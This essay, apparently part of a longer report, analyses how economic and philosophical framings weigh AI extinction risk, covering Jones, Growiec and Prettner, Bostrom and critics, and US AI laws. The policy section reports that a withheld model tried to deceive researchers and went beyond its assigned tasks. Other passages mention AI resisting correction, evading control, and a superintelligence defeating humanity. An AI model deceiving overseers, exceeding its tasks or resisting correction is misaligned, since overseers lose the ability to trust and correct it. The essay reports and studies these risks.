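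That assumption is hard to test because economists infer γ from choices between ordinary incomes, and nobody has observed how people value a thousandfold increase. In an Effective Altruism Forum post extending *The AI Dilemma*, Tom Houlden (2024) cites the economist Philip Trammell's argument that the ceiling may rise over time. No amount of money could buy antibiotics a thousand years ago, and future inventions might improve life in ways that money can't today. If AI doubled the ceiling from 7 to 14, the cutoff for infinite consumption would rise from 7.1% to about 54%.

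### Lives saved and lives risked

Halving mortality raises the cutoff far more than infinite consumption does. In the model, halving mortality raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With γ = 2, an AI that halved mortality but left growth at 2% would have a cutoff of about 26%, almost as high as the 29% for an AI that also brought 10% growth.

Jones explains that lives saved and lives risked are "in the same units". If a person has a yearly probability m of dying from ordinary causes and δ of dying in an extinction, their chance of surviving T years is e^(−(m+δ)T), so only the sum of the two risks matters to them. A medical advance that cuts m by half a percentage point exactly offsets a half-point increase in δ. Extra consumption offsets risk less directly, because its value shrinks as people get richer.

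This reasoning treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Jones acknowledges that many people think the second is worse, and that adopting this view could lower the cutoffs. *The Paradox of Doom*, by Growiec and Prettner, supports this view. It finds that people can partly or fully hedge against their own deaths, but not against extinction. For example, a parent who cares about her children loses less by dying if they outlive her, but extinction would kill them too.

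### Patience and two kinds of ceiling

In Jones's model, more concern for future generations makes a planner more careful about extinction if AI only raises consumption. When he cuts the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55%, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept for infinite consumption, with γ = 2, falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. This cutoff approaches zero as the discount rate does. Ordinary growth would bring later generations close to the ceiling on utility anyway, so AI mainly helps the generations before then, whereas extinction would harm all of them.

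If AI also halves mortality, the result reverses, and the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%. Lower mortality cuts the effective discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05%. This makes a constant yearly benefit worth 11 times as much in total, so a planner would accept up to a 10 in 11 chance (91%) of losing everything for that gain. As the discount rate with AI approaches zero, total welfare with AI grows without limit and the cutoff approaches 100%.

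Much of this effect comes from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. Ng's argument about limited matter rules out such permanent growth. Jones also gives a version in which the same number of people are born each year and everyone has the same fixed lifespan. If AI doubles that lifespan, the population doubles once and then stays constant. With no discounting, a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction in exchange for this doubling. That is much less than 91% but still far above any cutoff for consumption alone when γ is 2 or 3.

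The 91% figure also shows how a ceiling on utility from consumption differs from the ceiling on total value discussed earlier. With γ = 2, no year of life can score above 7, but society can add up any number of lives and years. The ceiling on utility from consumption limits what extra wealth can add, so it makes a planner more cautious about risking extinction to get rich. Unlike a ceiling on total value, it doesn't limit the loss from extinction, so a tiny cut in the risk could still outweigh saving a million people. Someone can accept either ceiling without the other, so we can't tell how cautious a planner will be just from knowing that the planner's utility is "bounded".

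### A much lower cutoff

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a far more cautious conclusion with a similar model in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They suppose that an AI able to do all economically valuable work takes over decision-making from people. If its goals match human interests, growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year. If they don't, everyone dies at once. With γ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, which they consider realistic, the cutoff for extinction risk is 0.28%. It is 45% with log utility and about 1 in 87,000 with γ = 2.

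Growiec and Prettner's cutoffs for γ above 1 are much lower than Jones's mainly because they value life more highly. Curvature doesn't explain the gap, since Jones's cutoff for γ = 2 is 4.9%. Growiec and Prettner give subsistence consumption the same utility as death, 0. Their cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. If average consumption is $40,000 a year, subsistence would cost less than a dollar a year. At γ = 1.5, a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. With Jones's value of life and all their other assumptions unchanged, their cutoff would be about 16% instead of 0.28%.

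Jones's figure has better support because it is based on what people give up to reduce their own risk of death. It may still be too low for extinction, which would also end everything people hope will outlast them. But the choice of a subsistence level doesn't justify a figure of 430, which would need a separate argument.

Growiec and Prettner also consider extinction that comes later. Under their baseline assumptions, a planner would build an AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as this happened at least 196 years after it took over. With log utility, 42 years would be enough. The 196 years follow mostly from the discount rate. At 3% a year, everything after that date has about 0.28% of the whole future's weight, which is why the two cutoffs match. Anyone who finds it unacceptable to build a machine that will certainly end humanity in two centuries should reject that discount rate.

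Discounting similarly reduces the weight given to the danger from an AI that starts with good goals but later departs from them and resists correction. If such an AI would kill everyone after 50 years, the planner accepts up to a 1.2% chance that the AI is of this kind, alongside a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction. In another version, the yearly risk rises with the logarithm of consumption, so rapid growth makes the danger worse every year and the planner never builds the AI.

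The paper also estimates how much consumption a planner with log utility would give up for safety. A planner with higher curvature would either refuse to build the AI or give up almost all consumption to avoid the risk. With log utility, the planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Because consumption in this scenario grows by 30% a year, that payment would set people back by only about seven years. Using Jones's figure for the disputed value of life would only lower the payment to about 80%. To remove a 1% immediate risk and a 1% chance of extinction after 50 years, the planner would give up about 25% of consumption. These estimates assume the payment removes the risk completely, which no known research programme can do. The paper doesn't estimate how much risk a given budget would remove, a question Jones took up in 2025.

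### Background risk and the option to wait

Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, compares building AI with a future without it that carries no extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that once any dangerous technology exists, halting technological progress also carries risk. Faster progress can bring protective technologies sooner, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. The growth rate that minimises total risk is therefore usually above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety.

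A background risk of extinction can raise the cutoff a lot. If never building AI carries a 5% risk of extinction, as in the three-policy example, the cutoff for γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to about 9.6%, so building now at a 6% risk would be better than never building. But if, as Growiec and Prettner think, the background risk is several orders of magnitude smaller than the risk from an AI with the wrong goals, it changes the cutoff very little.

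Jones also leaves out the option of building the AI later, when it might be safer, but his numbers allow a rough estimate of how much safer it would have to be to justify waiting. Suppose γ = 2, building now carries a 6% extinction risk, and society can instead wait ten years, with ordinary growth and no extinction risk during the wait. If AI brings 10% growth but doesn't lower mortality, waiting is better if it cuts the risk below about 5.3%. If AI also halves mortality, waiting has to cut the risk below about 0.25%, because another ten years of today's mortality would leave the population permanently about 5% smaller. In the three-policy example, waiting cuts the risk to 4%, which is enough in the first case but not the second.

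Houlden adds ordinary growth and delay to Jones's first model. With nearly log utility, 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly risk, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15 if the economy would grow 2% without it. Houlden then assumes AI would bring 30% growth and considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk by 5% or 10% of its value. The pause helps only if the curvature of utility is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls by the larger amount. At best it raises the value of the future by 3.27%, and in other cases it lowers it by around 0.4%. With higher curvature, a planner would run the AI for only a few years anyway, so the pause removes less risk.

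Houlden also calculated how long the pause should be if each year of it lowered the risk by about 10%. He originally found that not pausing was best in many cases, but in 2025 he reported an error in the code and published corrected results that favour a pause in some of those cases. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman give another reason for delay. As *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises their work, society should sometimes adopt a transformative technology gradually if its harms are uncertain and the people who adopt it don't bear all of them.

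The same paper objects that models that count only consumption, utility or survival leave out much of what makes a life good. For instance, Jones's planner would rate permanent tyranny as highly as a free society if people in both were equally rich and lived equally long.

Companies that build AI also don't choose as a single planner would. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build AI that matches human abilities. When the market is larger than a critical size, the firms race even though success has a negative expected value for them. A firm might therefore go ahead at a risk above its own cutoff. In some versions of the model, mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor make society better off.

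## Counting only the people alive now

Many people don't count future generations when weighing extinction risk, but the lives of the eight billion people alive today are a lot to lose on their own. Some economists and philosophers argue that the interests of people alive now justify spending heavily on safety. Bostrom argues that those same interests may justify accepting a high risk of extinction to get superintelligence soon. Neither argument treats extinction as infinitely bad.

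### The price of a small risk

Governments compare safety measures using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. As Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, researchers estimate this value by asking people what they would pay or by observing what they do, such as how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

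The figure applies only to small risks, since few people would sell their life for $10 million. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this method to AI. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $85,000. In the three-policy example, cutting the risk of building now from 6% to 5% would also be worth $100,000 to each American. For comparison, Jones cites Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity during the pandemic, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

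How much to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. Jones assumes that AI will be developed and that a single extinction risk comes at the end of a decade. In his baseline, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything. Spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of money could remove more than half. He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

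Nobody knows the values of these inputs, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations. He drew the initial risk from between 0% and 2%, and also varied the other main inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Optimal spending is zero when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. By Jones's calculation, this happens if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

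These results are hard to reconcile with the $10 million figure. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. It would cut the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. The discrepancy arises because Jones's formula measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as if it were one, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is.

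With both sides measured in years, optimal spending in the baseline is zero, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk passes about 2.4%. Optimal spending is 8.3% of GDP a year at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. The simulations use the same formula, so their average is too high as well.

Heavy spending may still be justified. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Those estimates include outcomes that people might survive, but even a 5% risk of extinction would justify spending far more than 1% of GDP if his assumptions about effectiveness are right. If society also counts future people, but only as many as are alive today, Jones estimates that the value at stake triples, and spending about 2.7% of GDP a year would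 be worthwhile even at a 1% risk.

### A package of cheaper measures

Shulman and Thornley make a more modest case based on the risk of global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put that risk at 17% over a century and about 1.85% over the next decade. This gives an American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in that decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

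They propose a package of measures that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes protective equipment, prototype vaccines, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They calculate its benefits using assumptions that are mostly unfavourable to their own argument:

1. The package cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe kills at least five in every nine people, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
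3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays all the costs now and gets the benefit in ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive now. The package therefore passes the test even if later generations and foreigners are given no weight. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

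The first step is the weakest, because no study measures how much the package would reduce the risk. The paper defends 0.1 percentage points as a modest reduction that the package could plausibly achieve. On the paper's cautious figures, the package would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.06 points. Most of the money goes to preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance. That $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000.

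Cost-benefit analysis also limits how much a government should spend. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On the cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone, though a group of countries could sensibly share the cost. Under lexical priority, the United States would have to pay for it. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject a policy based on the value of future generations because it would demand extreme sacrifices, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. The second claim is plausible if cheap measures would remove most of the risk that governments can remove.

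### Forty years against 1,400

People alive today could also miss the chance to live much longer if AI arrives late. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He also assumes that superintelligence would let everyone stay as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years.

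If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

If AI added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the cutoff would be 33%. These figures are much higher than most of Jones's earlier cutoffs for AI that only makes people richer, because in this simple model extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

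The calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model adds the option of waiting while safety research continues. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety research shrinks the extinction risk. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before AI can help them. The two effects balance when the extinction risk has fallen to

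(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and m₁ at 1/1,400. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, society should launch once the risk is down to about 19%. If it removes 50% a year, society should wait until the risk is about 3%. If it removes only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that society should launch at any risk below about 69%. Society should wait longest when the initial risk is very high and progress is fairly slow.

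The 2.5% death rate overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. This rate is below 2.5% because most people are still far from old age. With a death rate of 0.8% and safety progress of 10% a year, society should launch at a risk of about 6%, not 19%. The correction matters less for long delays, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

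In the three-policy example, waiting cuts the risk from 6% to 4%. That reduction is worth a delay of up to about ten months at the death rate Bostrom uses, or about three years at the actual death rate.

### Discounting and a better life

Bostrom then adds three refinements. He discounts later years at 3% a year, assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good, and finally treats additional life as worth less the more of it a person gets. Each column of delays in the table adds one refinement to the column before.

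| Initial risk | Risk removed each year | Life-years only | With discounting | With better life | With γ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

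The refinements hardly matter when safety research makes fast progress, but when progress is slow they can change the answer from launching immediately to waiting a generation. Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest, but the third row shows how much their length can depend on a discount rate and a guess about the quality of future life.

Discounting has an even larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. At 3% a year, 1,400 years count as only about 33, and 40 years count as about 18, so the cutoff falls from 97% to 44%. Doubling the quality of life raises it to 72%, and the last refinement lowers it to 61%. These figures are still very high, but the 97% comes largely from giving a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as one next year.

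### How curvature can bring back minus infinity

Bostrom's last refinement uses the same kind of utility function as Weitzman and Jones, x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), but x is a person's total remaining life, adjusted for discounting and quality, instead of consumption. His values of γ are therefore not comparable with theirs. He takes them from studies of how people value extra years of life, which suggest a γ between 0.15 and 0.35, and uses 0.26 as his middle value.

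With that value, doubling a person's remaining life multiplies its utility by about 1.7, however long it already is, so utility has no upper limit. Without discounting, the cutoff for a life of 1,400 years falls only from 97% to 93%, and a life of about 20,000 years would justify a 99% risk of immediate death. This doesn't show at a 3% discount rate, because even an endless life is then worth only about 33 years at today's quality. But if the quality of life could also rise without limit, the cutoff would again approach 100%. Bostrom also tries a utility function with an upper limit and finds broadly similar delays.

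If γ is 1 or more, however, no benefit can justify a launch under this formula if it carries any chance of killing everyone at once. When γ is 1, utility is the logarithm of remaining life. Immediate extinction leaves people with no remaining life, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Utility at zero is also minus infinity for any higher γ. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of immediate extinction therefore gives the launch an expected utility of minus infinity.

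Someone could reach this result without deciding that extinction is infinitely bad, just by choosing a utility function that looks ordinarily cautious. The result is also very unstable. If society waits one day before launching, a failed launch leaves everyone with a day of life instead of none, and the logarithm of one day is finite. The acceptable risk, compared with never launching, therefore jumps from zero to about 27%.

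The infinity arises because the function counts only the years a person lives after the decision. If it counted a person's whole life, including 30 years already lived, immediate death would have a finite utility and the cutoff with γ = 1 would be about 78%. Jones avoids the infinity by giving death a utility of 0 and applying curvature only to what living people consume. Bostrom avoids it because he uses only values of γ below 1.

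### A short pause near the end

Bostrom doesn't favour slowing AI development at every stage. He expects safety research to be most productive once developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. He expects safety progress to slow again once they have solved the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once the system exists, the yearly rate rises to 70% for about four months, falls to 25% for the following year, then returns to 5%. The five years of waiting remove 23% of the risk, and the first 1.3 years of a pause remove 48% of what is left. The best pause lasts about nine months if the risk today is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

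If developers could also bring the system forward, the best policy in both cases would be to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the burst of progress, which he has plausible reasons to expect but has not measured. If the burst never came, developers who had hurried would have given up five years of safety research for nothing. The advice also depends on developers being willing to pause once they have a valuable product and competitors close behind.

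Bostrom adds that a fixed pause is worse than a policy of letting safety tests determine the launch date, sooner if the system passes and later if it fails. He also says a pause could backfire by coming too early, pushing the work towards less careful developers, or becoming permanent. He says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

Launching AI soon is compatible with spending heavily on safety. If the death rate is 0.8% a year and a life is valued at $10 million, a year's delay costs about $78,000 a person, assuming AI would have prevented all those deaths. Spending 5% of US GDP comes to about $4,250 a person. If spending and delay could reduce risk by the same amount, spending would cost much less. Delay makes more sense for research that more money can't speed up.

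### Objections to Bostrom's model

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom ignores future people, even though Bostrom's own earlier work did much to establish their importance. Bostrom acknowledges this limit and leaves the wider analysis for later. Häggström thinks that is not good enough, because readers may treat the results as advice and the later analysis may come too late.

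Even a little concern for future people can justify a much longer wait before launch. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. In Bostrom's basic model, people who care only about their own life expectancy would wait 9.4 years and launch at a 19% risk. People willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who might come later could wait almost 20 years and launch at about a 6% risk.

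On the forum LessWrong, Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the narrow view as a complete theory. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can usefully work out what each part implies. This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but it also means nobody should use the 97% cutoff as a limit for real policy.

Other critics on the forum said that the model misrepresents the preferences of even the people it counts, because people want their children to have happy lives and many want humanity to continue after they die. One critic imagined everyone becoming infertile but otherwise living happily. Most politicians would call that a catastrophe, but a model that counts only the welfare of people now alive would show no loss. Häggström suspects that ordinary people would find it crazy to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a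 chance to live to 1,000.

Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people might want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. This doesn't cover a wish for humanity itself to survive. On that point, he argued in the discussion that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend much less on storing nuclear waste and preventing climate change than on services for people today.

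Another commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. That is evidence against the idea that most people consider extinction infinitely bad, but it doesn't show that they would accept a 19% chance of it for longer lives.

Consent is a separate problem. Häggström thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree might go too far, since it would amount to banning superintelligence, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent first. He notes that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. When a forum critic complained that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's wishes, Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still want an analysis of the risks. But a patient chooses for one person, while a launch would also expose people who had refused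 to the risk. People's interests also conflict because, as Bostrom acknowledges, those who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than those who are young and comfortable.

### What if AI doesn't extend life?

Bostrom's high cutoffs also depend on AI adding centuries to people's lives. Some commenters doubted that everyone would get the treatments. Others thought medicine might extend life without superintelligence, or that a badly designed AI might leave people in permanent servitude. The model leaves out permanent servitude because it has no outcome worse than death.

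The table shows how the cutoff for launching immediately falls if a successful launch has only some chance of extending life to 1,400 years and otherwise leaves it at 40 years.

| Chance that AI extends life | Cutoff without discounting | Cutoff with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |

Without discounting, even a 1% chance of the longer life would justify a 25% risk of killing everyone, much like the gambles that critics call fanatical. With discounting, the cutoff quickly falls closer to Jones's levels as life extension becomes less likely. Neither column includes AI's other benefits, such as greater wealth.

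One critic said that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on slim hopes of immortality. The criticism would be correct if the possible lifespan had no limit and people didn't discount future years. But a one-in-a-million chance of 1,400 more years of life adds only about half a day to life expectancy, so it would justify a risk of no more than about 1 in 30,000.

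Bostrom agrees that medical progress from another source would strengthen the case for waiting. In one scenario where a system with a 50% risk is ready now, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. If other treatments had already cut the death rate to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or almost 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5%.

### Barnett's case against an overriding priority

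Matthew Barnett, a critic of proposals to pause AI, also thinks that extinction shouldn't override everything else. He says the deaths of eight billion people would be a devastating tragedy but would not necessarily destroy the value of the whole future, because a civilisation of AIs might continue after AI killed humanity, and their lives might have value too. He therefore rejects the view that even the smallest cut in extinction risk justifies immense sacrifices by people alive now. He adds that people who would accept billions of early deaths to protect humanity's distant future are the ones who undervalue actual human lives.

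The part of this argument about AI civilisation requires great confidence that the AIs' lives would be valuable. Suppose survival would lead to 10³² future lives, and there is a 90% chance that AIs would create as much value without us. The expected loss from extinction would still be 10³¹ lives, enough to outweigh any benefit to people alive today. Barnett could reply that humanity is unlikely to last in its present form anyway, so its survival now would secure less of that value than the calculation assumes.

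His argument from present lives doesn't need any view about AIs. AI could prevent at most 620 million deaths in ten years, which equals the expected deaths from a 7.8% chance of killing eight billion people. If AI would prevent all of those deaths, then counting deaths alone, a ten-year delay is worthwhile only if it cuts extinction risk by more than 7.8 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of them, a cut of 0.8 points would be enough.

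## What each framing tells AI policymakers to do

Governments and AI companies have to decide whether to release particular models, how much risk to tolerate, whether to pause or ban development, and how much to spend on safety. The table shows what five of the framings recommend. The last three weigh benefits against risks, so they often agree unless the numbers are extreme.

| Framing | Releasing a model | Tolerable extinction risk | Pausing or banning AI | Safety budget | What the decision-maker has to know |
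|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite disvalue | Ties with withholding it | Only zero | All policies tie | All budgets tie | Whether any option has no risk at all |
| Lexical priority | Only if withholding it isn't safer | The lowest possible | Whichever policy has the lowest risk | Everything that still cuts the risk | Which option has the lowest risk |
| Unbounded utility | If the benefits outweigh the added risk | Depends on the benefits, but tiny if the future is vast | Whichever has the highest expected utility | Until more spending costs more than it saves | The probabilities, and how much value the future holds |
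| Bounded utility | Same test, with a capped loss | Depends on the benefits and the ceiling | Same test | Same test | The probabilities, and where the ceiling is |
| Risk weighting | Same test, with extra weight on the worst outcomes | Lower, if extinction is the worst outcome | Favours the safer policy more strongly | Usually larger | The probabilities, including those of futures worse than extinction, and how cautious to be |

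Suppose releasing a new model would add 0.1 points to the value of survival, on the scale of the three-policy example, and raise the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. Expected utility favours the release if extinction would lose less than 10,000 points. With r(p) = p², which gives a small risk about twice its usual weight, the limit is about 5,000. Both rules would allow the release if extinction scored −1,000. If withholding the model carries no extinction risk, lexical priority forbids the release, and so does unbounded utility with 10³² future lives at stake.

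Now suppose another month of testing would halve the added risk, at a loss of only 0.001 points. The testing is worthwhile if the loss from extinction is above 200 points, so someone who would allow the release could still insist on the extra month.

### How existing rules treat catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, define catastrophic risk the same way. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident has to involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. An incident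 that seriously injured 51 people would therefore fall under the same definition as one that caused human extinction.

SB 53 requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The RAISE Act requires identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The safety incidents covered by the RAISE Act include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives the full list.

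Neither law sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. The phrase "foreseeable and material" works like a rule for ignoring very small probabilities, but nobody has specified the threshold. Once a risk passes it, the laws mostly require information, which costs developers far less than giving up a model. According to the text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature intended to create more transparency. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Judging whether a risk is reasonable usually means comparing it with what would be lost by avoiding it, as in an expected utility calculation.

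The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in December 2026, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a full licensing regime. The bill could fit almost any framing, because the outcome depends on the standard for approval. A regulator that insisted on zero risk would approve nothing. One that followed lexical priority would approve a model only if releasing it left humanity at least as safe as withholding it, even if the model might cure diseases. The rival SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, but someone would still have to decide how much danger is unacceptable.

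*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) mentions both an existential threat to humankind and great opportunities for science, so Schiff's reasons don't show which standard he would want.

The US government already approves some AI model releases informally. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July 2026 the Trump administration agreed to a broad launch.

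Companies also decide for themselves not to release models. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. According to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), the model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks.

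OpenAI's decision resembles a threshold rule, under which a company withholds a model that fails, however useful it is. But the threshold concerns behaviour in tests, which a company can observe, so OpenAI didn't need to estimate a probability of extinction to apply it. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Under lexical priority, it could have done so only if it thought withholding the successor would leave humanity no safer.

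Anthropic's approach looks more like cost-benefit analysis. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment of its own risks, lists a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company. Under infinite disvalue or lexical priority, ordinary benefits could not offset a risk of extinction.

### Putting a number on tolerable risk

Most developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these thresholds are proxies for risk and don't express how likely or severe a harm would be. It cites several proposals to connect the thresholds to numerical risk tiers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether they state a risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability.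 Google DeepMind's framework, which refers only to "severe harm", scored 0% on that criterion.

Other industries have numerical limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Below that limit, companies must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This approach sets a limit that no benefit can override and allows ordinary trade-offs below it.

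Regulators could easily apply the same limit to the American definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at a similar number of deaths. But it would be far too lenient for extinction. A 1 in 5,000 chance per year of killing 50 people means 0.01 expected deaths a year, while the same chance of killing eight billion means 1.6 million. Keeping expected deaths at 0.01 would require a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year, which no test could verify.

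One reply is that advanced AI would bring much larger benefits than a chemical plant. If AI's benefits were a million times as large, the limit would rise proportionally, to about 1 in 800,000 a year. Cost-benefit reasoning like this can produce a very strict limit without treating extinction as infinitely bad.

The first atomic bomb test provides a precedent for setting a limit on extinction risk. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of an advanced AI.

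A numerical limit like Compton's implies a value for extinction. Suppose survival is worth 100 points without AI and 110 with it, and there is no other risk of extinction. Someone who would accept a risk of at most three in a million to get AI must think the loss from extinction is about 3.3 million points, or 333,000 times the gain from AI. A regulator that found this ratio too high would have to raise the limit. If it doubled its estimate of AI's benefits, it should roughly double the limit.

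### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for a ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument is roughly this:

1. Developers grow AI systems by training them and can't reliably choose the goals that result.
2. A superintelligence made this way would therefore want things that people don't want.
3. It could defeat humanity, and it would use up resources that people need to live.
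4. Safety methods would have to work the first time, because a failure would kill everyone.
5. Governments should therefore stop anyone from building superintelligence with anything like present methods.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that extinction is likely mainly because humanity would get no second chance, and engineers usually make complicated systems safe by learning from failures. This argument does not require treating extinction as infinitely bad. Schell also stressed that humanity would get no second chance, but he used this to argue that the stakes were infinite.

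If they are right, ordinary expected utility supports them. Suppose building now has a 95% chance of killing everyone and the other numbers from the three-policy example stay the same. With extinction valued at 0, building now scores 5.5 and never building scores 95. Building now would score higher only if survival with AI were worth more than 1,900, which is 19 times the value of survival without it.

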